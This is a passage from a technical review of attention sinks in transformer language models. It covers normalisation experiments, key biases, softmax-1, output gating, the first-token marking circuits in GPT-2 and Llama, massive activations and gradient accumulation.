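The two sigmoid rows are the most informative comparison because the models differ only in whether the head divides by the sum. Going from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid changes the function as well as the normalisation. In the sigmoid models, 30% of heads are sink heads with the division and fewer than 1% are without it. The losses are 3.74 and 3.70 respectively, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the lack of sinks in the second model. Gu and colleagues could not make the same comparison for ELU plus one because the normalised version failed to train.

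Dividing by a sum produces sinks only where it stops the head from reducing its total attention. The model in the last row fits this explanation, even though it divides by a sum and has no sinks, because its similarities can be negative. Its divisor is the larger of 1 and the absolute value of their sum, so positive and negative weights can offset each other, and the head can be switched off by bringing their total close to zero. Ran-Milo's conditions lead to the same conclusion, as they exclude this kind of attention.

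Gu and colleagues also kept softmax but changed what the attention weights add up to. The sink rate fell from 29.10% with a sum of 2 to 9.41% with a sum of 0.2 and 3.59% with a sum of 0.1, then rose slightly to 4.53% with a sum of 0.05. Multiplying every weight by a constant is the same as multiplying the value matrix by that constant, which the model could learn to do or undo by itself. Gu and colleagues show that the change is equivalent to giving one of the head's matrices a different starting size and different optimizer settings. The drop in sink rate may therefore reflect how fast that matrix can change during training, and is probably not a dose-response effect of normalisation.

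The main result also held in a model with 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The loss in this model was slightly worse with sigmoid (3.10) than with softmax (3.07), although sigmoid had been slightly better in the small model. The small model's sink rate under unnormalised sigmoid stayed below 1% for every learning rate and weight decay that Gu and colleagues tried.

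The asterisks matter because the sink rate assumes attention weights that sum to one. When they don't, Gu and colleagues compute proxy scores by dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, using absolute values where weights can be negative. The model never uses these scores. They measure the first token's share of a head's total attention, however small that total is.

The proxy score can distort the comparison in both directions. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.01 and 63 others 0.0001 each pays almost no attention to any token, but its proxy score for the first token is 61%, so it looks like a sink head. This error would inflate the sink rate, which makes the near-zero results more convincing. The opposite error is also possible, because a sigmoid weight can't exceed 1. If the first token has a weight of 1 and the other 63 have 0.1 each, its proxy score is only 14%,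 below the threshold of 0.3, even though it gets ten times as much attention as any other token.

The second error probably doesn't explain the whole result. The unnormalised models also lack the massive activations that accompany sinks in softmax models, and measuring those activations doesn't depend on attention weights. Still, 0.44% and 18.18% don't measure quite the same quantity, so the exact size of the drop is less informative than the fact that it is large.

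### Giving the attention somewhere else to go

If the first token only stores unneeded attention, a head with a better place to put that attention should stop using the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding a key bias to each head, a learned key that belongs to no token but that every position can attend to. They fixed its value at zero, so attending to it adds nothing to the head's output. For comparison, they trained models with both a learned key and a learned value, with only a learned value, and with an extra learned token at the start of every text.

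| Change to the model | Sink rate on the added element (%) | Sink rate on the first token (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.12 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

Every change that added a key moved the sink off the first token. The value bias did not, because it only adds a constant to the head's output and provides no other key to attend to. The loss hardly changed in any of the models, even when the sink could carry no information. This is good evidence that, at least in this model, the sink heads didn't rely on anything stored in the first token.

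The key bias also attracted four times as many sink heads as the first token had. One plausible reason is that a bias works as a sink from the beginning, whereas a model must first learn to give the first token a distinctive key and a small value. Many of the small model's heads may have had a use for a sink before training had produced one. Even when Gu and colleagues allowed only one of the 96 coordinates in each head's key bias to differ from zero, 32% of heads became sink heads on the bias.

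A further experiment gave the bias a fixed value other than zero, which made it a worse place to put attention. With a value of length 1 pointing along a single coordinate, 70.03% of heads still used the bias as a sink. This fell to 44.43% at length 5 and 1.51% at length 20, while the sink rate on the first token rose from zero to 25.88%. The validation loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72. This supports the part of the argument about near-zero values more directly than any other experiment, because only the length of the bias's value changed.

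A related method requires no new parameters. *From Attention to Activation* replaces softmax with a function called softmax-1, which adds one to the denominator:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(x)_i = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{1 + \sum_j \exp(x_j)}$$

Since $1 = \exp(0)$, this is equivalent to adding a key whose logit is always 0 and whose value is zero. To switch off, a head lowers the logits of all the real tokens. Their combined weight falls to 10% when their logits are about −6.4 for 64 tokens, or about −9.8 for 2,048 tokens. A softmax head needs almost the same logit gaps between its sink and the other tokens.

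When softmax-1 replaced softmax in a GPT-2 model, with nothing else changed, the first token's share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%, and the share of query-head pairs in which it was the most attended token fell from 53% to 2%. Perplexity also fell slightly, from 31.9 to 31.6 in a model with 60 million parameters and from 22.9 to 22.7 in one with 130 million. The paper's headline drop, from 65% to 3.3%, comes from a larger model that also used a new optimizer, so the smaller models are the better test of softmax-1.

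However, softmax-1 may not remove every sink. Gu and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues had already tried it and found that other tokens near the start could still act as sinks. The function's constant zero logit lets a head switch off, but not every head necessarily learns to use it.

### Gates on the output

Output gating leaves softmax as it is. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a learned gate:

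$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is the rescaled residual stream at the current position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The sigmoid keeps every gate value between 0 and 1. The attention weights must still sum to one, but when the gate is near zero, how they are distributed across tokens has little effect on the gated output.

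Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of attention across layers in a standard model, but only 4.8% with the gate. In layer 21, its share fell from 83% to 4%. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in their pair of Pythia-style models, where the first token's average share was 8.4% in the standard model and 1.3% in the gated one. The gated model's figure is no higher than evenly spread attention would give, so by this measure it had no first-token sink left.

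A gate acts on a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights, so it can't directly reduce attention to the first token. The reduction has to come from training. If the gate can already bring the head's output close to zero, learning a sink helps much less. Gating is therefore the best evidence that normalisation isn't sufficient to cause sinks, because the attention weights still sum to one and no sink develops.

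Kim and colleagues also examined how the gate changes a trained model's outputs. When many positions attend to the same sink token, their outputs share a component, which shows up as a dominant pattern in how the outputs vary across positions. In a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, patterns closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their standardised variance after gating, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. When Kim and colleagues replaced the separate gate values for each coordinate with their average, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%. So the gate specifically weakens what the sink adds, beyond scaling down the whole output. It also reduces the training gradients that reach the first token's value.

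Qiu and colleagues found that gating also lowered perplexity, from 6.026 to 5.761 in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. The gates added 201 million parameters, and using the same number for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A simpler version with one gate value per head reached 5.792 with 1.6 million extra parameters. The whole gain can't be credited to the missing sinks, because a gate also adds a nonlinear step between two matrices that otherwise act as one. But the improvement shows that a large model can do without a strong first-token sink if its heads have another way to switch off.

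### The sink as an implicit gate

If a gate can replace a sink, perhaps the sink was working as a gate all along. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, make this precise. Let $\alpha_{is}$ be the attention that position $i$ pays to the sink, and assume that the sink's value is zero. The head's output is then

$$o_i = \sum_{j \neq s} \alpha_{ij} v_j = (1 - \alpha_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} v_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{is}}$$

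The weights $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ sum to one over all tokens except the sink. The head therefore outputs a weighted average of those tokens' value vectors, multiplied by $1 - \alpha_{is}$. This factor is near 0 when nearly all of the attention is on the sink and near 1 when almost none is.

The factor even has the same mathematical form as Qiu and colleagues' gate:

$$1 - \alpha_{is} = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_{j \neq s} e^{x_{ij}} - x_{is}\Big)$$

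where $x_{ij}$ is the logit for token $j$. In the earlier example with 63 keys at 0 and a sink at 6.3, the expression in brackets is about −2.2 and the gate is at 0.1. When one key rises to 10, the expression becomes about 3.7 and the gate opens to 0.975.

The formulas are similar, but a sink gate opens when keys other than the sink's match the query well, whereas Qiu and colleagues' gate depends only on the vector at the current position, without comparing the query with any key. Their gate can also vary by coordinate, while a sink scales a head's entire output by one number.

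The equation is exact if the sink's value is zero. Real sinks have small values, so it holds approximately, and Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value to zero caused negligible loss of performance. They also offer some evidence that it is useful to think of the sink as a gate. They trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters and tracked how unevenly the heads of a layer contribute. The imbalance rose sharply early in training in gated models but gradually in standard models, as we would expect if standard models first had to build a gate out of the first token. Other differences between the architectures could also produce this result.

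According to Fu and colleagues, several released models include one of these changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from 2025, adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, which amounts to softmax-1 with an adjustable threshold. DeepSeek-V4 also has such a term, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use output gates. These models show that the changes work at scale, but they aren't controlled tests of what causes sinks. Fu and colleagues also write that DeepSeek-V4's learned term doesn't absorb all the spare attention and that the first token can still receive a substantial amount.

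### Why normalisation doesn't pick the token

The sum-to-one constraint applies equally to all tokens. It makes a token with an easily recognised key and a small value useful, but it doesn't determine which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues added a key bias, the sink moved there, but it returned to the first token when they paired the bias with a large value vector.

*From Attention to Activation* attributes the sink's position at the first token to causal masking, since the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. It tests this with a GPT-2 model trained with ordinary softmax, in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another. Every position could therefore attend to all ten. The model still developed a sink, but at the fifth token, which dominated the attention map.

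The result supports the idea that causal masking favours the first token, but also shows that masking can't fully explain sinks. All ten tokens were equally visible and equally subject to normalisation, yet attention didn't spread out among them. The paper doesn't explain why the fifth token became the sink. In the same paper, a model without position encodings still favoured its first token under the normal mask, although less strongly, so position encodings aren't an obvious explanation. To explain how one token becomes the sink, we have to look at how small differences between tokens grow during training.

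## How does training turn the first token into a sink?

The causal mask makes the first token different from every other token before training begins, and gradient descent seems to amplify that difference. The best-developed account describes a feedback loop in which growing attention to the first token shrinks its value vector, and the smaller vector makes the token a better target for further attention. Researchers have observed both changes during training. They have also worked out how some trained models mark the first token so that heads in later layers can find it, but how training produces this mechanism is mostly inferred.

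### What sets the first token apart

Because the first token attends only to itself, its output in each head is its own value vector. Its residual stream therefore depends only on its own embedding, and Gu and colleagues point out that a feed-forward network alone could have computed it. If every text opens with a BOS token, each head has the same key and value at the first position every time, so its query matrix can learn to match that key. Later tokens have less stable vectors because they depend on the tokens before them, and no later token is visible from every position.

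Gu and colleagues removed this difference by feeding models text made of a single repeated token. The sink rate fell from above 90% on natural text to 0% in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, but only from 77% to 62% in GPT2-XL.

The zeros follow from how attention averages values. If all positions enter a layer with the same vector, their values are identical, and because the attention weights sum to one, any weighted average equals that same value. Every position therefore leaves the layer with the same vector, and this repeats in every later layer. Rotary encoding preserves the pattern because it changes the attention scores and not the values, but GPT-2 breaks it by adding a different learned vector at each position.

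On repeated text, every position in the Llama and Mistral models has the first token's state, including its massive activations. The models still form sinks, but attention spreads over all the positions, which leaves the first token far below the 0.3 threshold. In these models, the first token's state attracts attention, and position matters because it normally gives only one token that state.

Gu and colleagues found sinks in models trained with each of six positional schemes: fixed absolute vectors, learned absolute vectors, relative biases, ALiBi (a penalty that grows with distance), rotary encoding, and no encoding. The first token can therefore become a sink without a position signal, because the causal mask alone distinguishes it from later tokens.

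### The Bigram-Backcopy task

The first token being recognisable doesn't explain why a head would attend to it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies this with an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence starts with a BOS token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from Shakespeare's text. The three most frequent characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. A trigger is always followed by a copy of the character before it, so "r" and then "e" is followed by another "r".

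A feed-forward network can handle the random characters because doing so requires only the current character, but copying requires attention. Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and a single head, and it learned this division of work. At a trigger, the head attends to the previous character. Elsewhere it attends to BOS, whose value vector is the shortest in the sequence. Setting the head's output to zero ruins the copying but leaves the other predictions unaffected, while removing the feed-forward network does roughly the reverse.

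Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere. This resembles the trigger task in Ran-Milo's proof, which shows what an accurate softmax model must end up doing. They wanted to know how training produces that behavior.

The prediction errors on both parts of the task fell almost to zero within the first 1,000 steps. Attention to BOS began to rise as the copying error fell. This timing makes sense because a head that can copy must have values that identify characters, and those values disturb the predictions wherever nothing needs copying. More surprisingly, the sink kept growing long after the errors had nearly vanished, with BOS's attention logit still rising and its value still shrinking.

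### Mutual reinforcement

To explain the late growth, Guo and colleagues reduced the model to the quantities that were still changing. Take a non-trigger character $v$ with $M$ ordinary characters in its context. Slightly rearranged, the scores that the simplified model gives to the possible next characters are

$$z_v = \log p_v + a_v \beta + (1-a_v)\,c, \qquad a_v = \frac{e^{\alpha_v}}{e^{\alpha_v}+M}$$

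Here $p_v$ is the true distribution of the next character, $\alpha_v$ is the head's logit for BOS, and $a_v$ is the resulting attention weight. BOS has the value $\beta$, and $c$ is the average value of the ordinary characters. The feed-forward network supplies $\log p_v$, which is already a perfect prediction. The two attention terms make it worse unless they add the same amount to every character's score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

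Let $q_v$ be the model's predicted distribution and $\pi_v$ the frequency of character $v$. Continuous gradient descent on the loss then gives

$$\dot\alpha_v = \pi_v\, a_v(1-a_v) \sum_j (p_{vj}-q_{vj})(\beta_j - c_j), \qquad \dot\beta_j = \sum_v \pi_v\, a_v\,(p_{vj}-q_{vj})$$

where the dots mark rates of change and the second sum covers the non-trigger characters. Characters that are common in the context have large entries in $c$, so the model predicts them too often. If $\beta$ is the same for every character, the first sum is positive and the logit rises.

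In the second equation, the attention weight scales the training signal that reaches BOS's value. The value receives hardly any signal when BOS's weight is an even share of 1/64, and about 58 times as much from the same error when the weight is 0.9.

Three results follow.

- **The logit grows logarithmically.** With $\beta$ fixed at a constant vector, $\alpha_v(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t + r_v(t)$, where $r_v$ stays bounded.
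- **The value flattens.** With every logit fixed at the same $\alpha$, $\beta$ approaches a constant vector minus $e^{-\alpha}Mc$. For a large $\alpha$ the second part disappears, and what remains is about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ times shorter than a random starting vector.
- **The loss has many minima.** Equal logits, combined with any $\beta$ of that form, give the lowest possible loss.

The factor of one half in the first result arises because the prediction error and the effect of changing the logit further both shrink like $e^{-\alpha}$ as $\alpha$ grows. The logit's growth rate is therefore proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$, which integrates to half the logarithm of training time. The sink keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 1.15 to the logit, and the attention left on ordinary characters falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

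Guo and colleagues reasonably conclude that sinks and small values reinforce each other, but the theorem proves less than this. Each rate holds with the other quantity fixed, and the logit grows at the same rate whether the constant $\beta$ is large or small. In this model, a value has to be harmless to attract attention, but it doesn't strictly have to be small.

The minima also include $\alpha = 0$, where no sink exists and $\beta$ exactly cancels the unwanted average. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but report that trained models still end up with a large $\alpha$. One likely reason is that the average $c$ varies across real sequences, whereas the simplified model assumes the same character counts in every context. No fixed $\beta$ can cancel a varying average, but a large logit $\alpha$ suppresses it in any context.

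Several other assumptions narrow the result. The attention pattern at triggers is already in place, the loss excludes triggers, the ordinary characters' values don't change, and the model has no layer normalisation. The theorem also assumes the sink's location, because BOS is the only token to which a non-trigger query can give a special logit. Guo and colleagues write that the causal mask favours BOS, but they don't derive this.

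Being first isn't enough to make a token a sink. In the paper's own ablation, the first character did not become a sink when the one-layer model had no BOS token in training, and triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead. Triggers probably qualify because the task's rules almost never place two side by side. The head therefore rarely has to copy a trigger, and the trigger's value can shrink with little effect on predictions, whereas the values of most other characters are needed for copying. BOS is a good sink because it's always present and the head never has to copy it.

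The full one-layer model, trained with the Adam optimizer, only partly matched the predicted growth. On a logarithmic time axis, its logit rose almost linearly from step 1,000 to 10,000, then accelerated, and levelled off at around step 100,000. The value shrank throughout. As predicted, neither change occurred in a version with ReLU attention, which solved the task within 200 steps. This comparison tests the loop as a whole, not each half separately.

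### Signs of the loop in large models

Heads in large models also switch between the two states. Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the loss on code and hardly changed it on Wikipedia. This head was the easiest to interpret. Another in the same layer tends to show the opposite pattern, and a third changes state from text to text with no visible difference between the two domains.

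Researchers tested layer 24 of OLMo-7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", using checkpoints from every 500 steps up to step 10,000 and at wider intervals up to step 449,000. The first token and the full stop together soon received more than 90% of the attention and kept it. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the first token's logit advantage grew, while the sink tokens' values fell well below those of the other tokens. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the test with 128 Wikipedia snippets.

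Both tests used texts of only eight tokens. In texts that short, even a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token about a third of it. The measured shares are far higher, so short texts can't explain the whole effect. The logit rose roughly logarithmically over part of the run, but Guo and colleagues call the match with their predicted growth rate inconclusive for large models.

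In the simplified model, training ends with every non-trigger query giving BOS nearly the same logit, and this prediction held up better. Guo and colleagues appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the OLMo test sentence and compared the logits each produced. The logits for the first token and the full stop varied much less than those for other words.

Attention to the first token and the size of its value could change together without each driving the other. One half of the loop, in which the value's size affects attention, has direct support from the key-bias experiment by Gu and colleagues, where heads stopped attending to the bias when its value was large. The other half, in which heavy attention shrinks the value, rests on the simplified model and on timing. The timing in OLMo fits this only loosely, since attention was already high before most of the drop in the values. The sink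 could form first and its value shrink afterwards. A better test would be to hold attention fixed during training and measure the value.

OLMo has no BOS token, yet its first token is almost always a sink. The first token was still a sink when Guo and colleagues shuffled the words of the test sentence, so the model must detect which token comes first, whatever the word is.

### How GPT-2 marks the first position

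GPT-2 has an easy way to recognise the first position, since it adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the embedding at each position $i$. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, turns $p_1$ into a sink. Its queries contain a learned bias $b_Q$, which adds the following term to the attention score for position $j$:

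$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input vector at position $j$. The term does not depend on the querying token, so it raises or lowers the attention score of position $j$ by the same amount for every later query. In most of the deeper layers, the term is unusually large at position 1.

The size comes from the first layer's feed-forward network, which maps $p_1$ to very large numbers in the few coordinates that $b_Q W_K^\top$ weights most. Ran-Milo and colleagues call the network's output on $p_i$, plus $p_i$ itself, the effective positional encoding. They changed one part of the model at a time and measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave to the first position, averaged over 300 texts.

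| Change | Attention on position 1 | Share of the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100.0 |
| Put $p_2$ in place of $p_1$ | 0.017 | 3.0 |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2 |
| Swap only the raw vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$ after the first layer | 0.557 | 99.0 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 | 50.3 |
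| Zero the key weights at the three largest coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2 |
| Zero the key weights at three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100.0 |
| Zero the first token's word embedding | 0.561 | 99.7 |

In the two swap rows, exchanging the raw position vectors after the first layer has no effect, while exchanging the processed versions reduces attention to position 1 to about the level it would get if attention were spread evenly. Later layers therefore depend on the position vector as processed by the feed-forward network. The word itself has almost no effect. This fits the repeated-token test, where GPT2-XL kept most of its sinks even though all the words were the same.

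Ran-Milo and colleagues describe each component as necessary, which is too strong for some of them. Removing the query bias leaves 45% of the attention, and zeroing the key weights at the three largest coordinates leaves 65%, so other routes must also lead to the sink. Skipping every feed-forward network also disrupts much else in the model, so that result is weak evidence about this circuit.

The paper does not claim that the circuit is general, because models without a query bias or without position vectors also develop sinks. The Llama models have neither, so they must identify the first token in some other way.

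### How Llama marks the first token

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* traces the difference in Llama-2-7B to averaging. At position 50, a head's output mixes up to 50 value vectors, which partly cancel out. An equally weighted average of 50 unrelated vectors would have a fiftieth of the variance of a single vector. The first token's output comes from a single value vector, so it keeps the full variance. In sequences of random tokens, the measured variance drops sharply after the first position, and the head's output matrix preserves the gap.

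The feed-forward network in layer 1 then amplifies it. This network has the form

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\mathrm{gate}}) \odot xW_{\mathrm{up}}\big)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and so works as a gate. A few hidden units, which the paper calls super neurons, have exceptionally large incoming weights. The first token's vector aligns with the gate weights of one of them, number 7890, and activates it strongly, while later tokens barely activate it. The neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero except in a few coordinates, so nearly all of the signal lands there, especially in coordinate 2533.

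In layer 2, RMSNorm leaves that coordinate about 260 times larger than the average one. The first token's key is then close to a multiple of a single row of the key matrix:

$$k_1 \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,(W_K)_{2533,:}$$

where $d$ is the size of the residual stream. In many heads the queries point mostly along this same direction, so almost every later token gives the first one a positive score. The sink appears in layer 2.

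This order could fill a gap in Xu's account of the early layers. If the feed-forward network in layer 1 writes the marker, it does so after that layer's heads have run, so layer 2 is the first that can use it. This explanation still needs checking in Xu's models, because they aren't Llama models.

The paper tests the chain with two interventions. Blocking the token at index 10 (counting from zero) from attending to anything before it makes it behave like a first token, and it immediately becomes a sink. So does pushing its attention output further from the average output:

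$$o'_{10} = \mu + \lambda\,(o_{10} - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over many random tokens and $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ has no such effect, so what matters is its distance from the average and not its length. Both interventions also work in Llama-3-8B.

The account also fits the repeated-token test. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so the neuron responds to every position as it does to the first token.

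Guo and colleagues found compatible evidence in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the feed-forward network from either layer 0 or layer 1 eliminates the first token's unusually large norm, but removing any other single layer does not. They also found heads in layer 0 that use BOS as a sink before any feed-forward network has run. In the clearest example, other tokens' queries align almost only with BOS's key, and BOS's value is already close to zero. A fixed BOS embedding evidently lets a head skip the steps that an ordinary first word requires.

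### Changes just before the sink

In some models the sink appears at different layers for different prompts, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* uses this variation to look for a sign of the sink in earlier layers. It places the sink at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token more than 30% of their attention. For each earlier layer, it collects the hidden states of all tokens in a matrix, subtracts their average, and computes the singular values, which show how the variation among tokens is spread across directions.

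Comparing prompts only within the same model and layer rules out depth as the explanation. Adding the singular values to measurements of current attention improved predictions of whether the sink would appear in the next layer, raising average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) from 0.857 to 0.913. In a stricter comparison, the gains were clearest within two or three layers of the sink, and there was no gain at four. On 372 new Qwen3 prompts, the gain exactly two layers ahead was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the singular values aren't a dependable warning sign of a sink.

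Changing only the singular values, after a layer has computed its attention, also altered later sinks. An edit in the direction learned from states close to a sink reduced sink strength by 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, but raised it by 0.056 in GPT-OSS. These effects are small and differ in sign. They show that the distribution of hidden states influences the sink, but they don't identify a common mechanism.

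Results from Qwen3 complicate the Llama account. Of 50 prompts, 10 had a sink by layer 3 and the other 40 by layer 7, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. In the first group, the sink therefore came before the activation that is supposed to cause it. The criterion for an extreme activation was strict, so it may have missed a smaller outlier that was enough to cause the sink. If not, some prompts form a sink in another way. Tests on Llama and Gemma models can't settle this, because their sinks appear so early that few or no layers come before them.

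### What researchers have seen during training

All of these circuits come from finished models, which leaves the training history of each step uneven.

| Step | Evidence about training |
|---|---|
| Attention to the first token grows | Observed in the toy model and in OLMo-7B |
| The first token's value shrinks | Observed in the toy model and in OLMo-7B |
| A small value attracts attention | Tested by training small models with fixed values |
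| Heavy attention shrinks the value | Derived for the simplified model; otherwise inferred from timing |
| Averaging sets the first token apart | Follows from the mask, but measured in finished models |
| An early feed-forward network learns to mark it | Inferred from finished models |
| Queries and keys align with the marker | Inferred from finished models |

An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so the variance gap should be there for training to use from the first step. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* tried to remove the gap during pretraining by rescaling each head's output to a standard size before the output matrix. In models with 152 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, sinks largely disappeared, and the average validation loss over four runs fell from 2.781 to 2.742.

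The sinks may have disappeared because the first token no longer stood out, or because sinks were no longer useful. Rescaling to a standard size also enlarges near-zero outputs, so a head can no longer contribute almost nothing by attending to a token with a small value vector. Testing a design that equalises the variance across positions but still allows near-zero outputs would distinguish the two explanations.

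Intermediate checkpoints could show whether the marking neuron or the matching queries develop first, or whether they develop together. Meta hasn't published Llama's, so outsiders can't check that model. OLMo's are public, but Guo and colleagues tracked its attention, values and norms, not the neurons that mark its first token.

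## Why do sink tokens grow massive activations during training?

Sink tokens probably grow massive activations because they accumulate training gradients from many later tokens, and a larger activation shrinks the gradient passed back to earlier layers. The main evidence is an experiment that weakened these gradients during pretraining. The massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. An older explanation holds that the massive activation comes first and leads to the sink. It describes trained models well, but several architectures develop sinks without massive activations.

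### How large they are

An activation is a single number in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (one layer's output for the whole text). The few largest values are much larger than all the others.

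| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 activations per layer, and at most four of them are massive. These are at coordinates 1415 and 2533. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* traced the signal that marks the first token to coordinate 2533.

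Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the network, and disappear near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or a few late blocks cancel the activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. They also tried every token in the vocabulary as the first token. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations in that position. Most of the exceptions in the models they tested were rare characters whose embeddings were still close to their starting values.

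The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite in LLaMA2-7B and raised it from 4.88 to 5,729 in LLaMA2-13B, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. The massive activations therefore act like a fixed bias term that the model depends on.

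### Why their size is a puzzle

RMSNorm passes only the direction of a token's vector to heads and feed-forward networks, so the vector's length alone shouldn't affect them. Enlarging a single coordinate changes the direction, but further increases soon have little effect. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except one, the normalised values depend on the large coordinate as follows (with a gain of 1).

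| Large coordinate before RMSNorm | Large coordinate after | Other coordinates after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.9 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 64.0 | 0.0064 |

No coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ after the rescaling. A value of 100 already gives the token a distinctive direction, and growth from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the normalised coordinate by only 0.2%. The effect on the forward pass therefore explains why a model develops an outlier, but hardly explains why the outlier grows this large.

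The zeroing test doesn't show whether the predictions depend on the length of the first token's vector. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that interventions of this kind often change a vector's direction as well as its length. Without its massive activations, the first token's vector would enter the next layer pointing in a very different direction, and this alone could ruin the predictions.

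The vector's length may still have an indirect use in the forward pass. Every layer adds to the residual stream, and a given addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that the middle blocks' additions to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. The size of these activations therefore helps the first token keep the same direction across dozens of layers. This benefit is plausible, but it doesn't explain why their size depends on the gradients in the experiments below.

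### How gradients pile up on a sink

Chen and colleagues start from the backward pass, in which training works out how each part of the model should change to reduce the loss. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at position $t$. The gradient that reaches the value vector at position $s$ is then

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the attention that position $t$ pays to position $s$. Attention weights therefore route information in both directions. They carry values forward from the sink to later tokens, and they carry those tokens' gradients back to the sink. Guo and colleagues' simplified model already contained a case of this, since the attention weight on BOS scaled the training signal that reached its value.

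Suppose a head reads 2,048 tokens and every position gives half its attention to the first token. That token receives a total attention mass of about 1,024, while the other 2,047 tokens receive about 0.5 each on average. If every position instead attended evenly to the tokens it could see, the first token would receive only about 8.

A mass of 1,024 doesn't necessarily produce a gradient 1,024 times as large, because gradients from different positions can cancel out. Chen and colleagues treat each $g_t$ as a shared average $\mu$ plus noise, and prove that

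$$M_s^2\|\mu\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}\|^2 \;\le\; M_s^2\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2 S_s + \rho\,(M_s^2 - S_s)$$

Here $M_s = \sum_t a_{ts}$ is the attention mass, $S_s = \sum_t a_{ts}^2$, $\sigma^2$ limits the noise at each position, and $\rho$ limits how strongly the noise at different positions is correlated. In the example, $M_s$ is 1,024 and $S_s$ is 512. If all the later gradients are identical, the sum is 1,024 times as long as one of them. If they are independent noise, it is typically about $\sqrt{512} \approx 23$ times as long. The lower bound is informative only if the gradients share a component, and the theorem assumes that they have the same average at every position.

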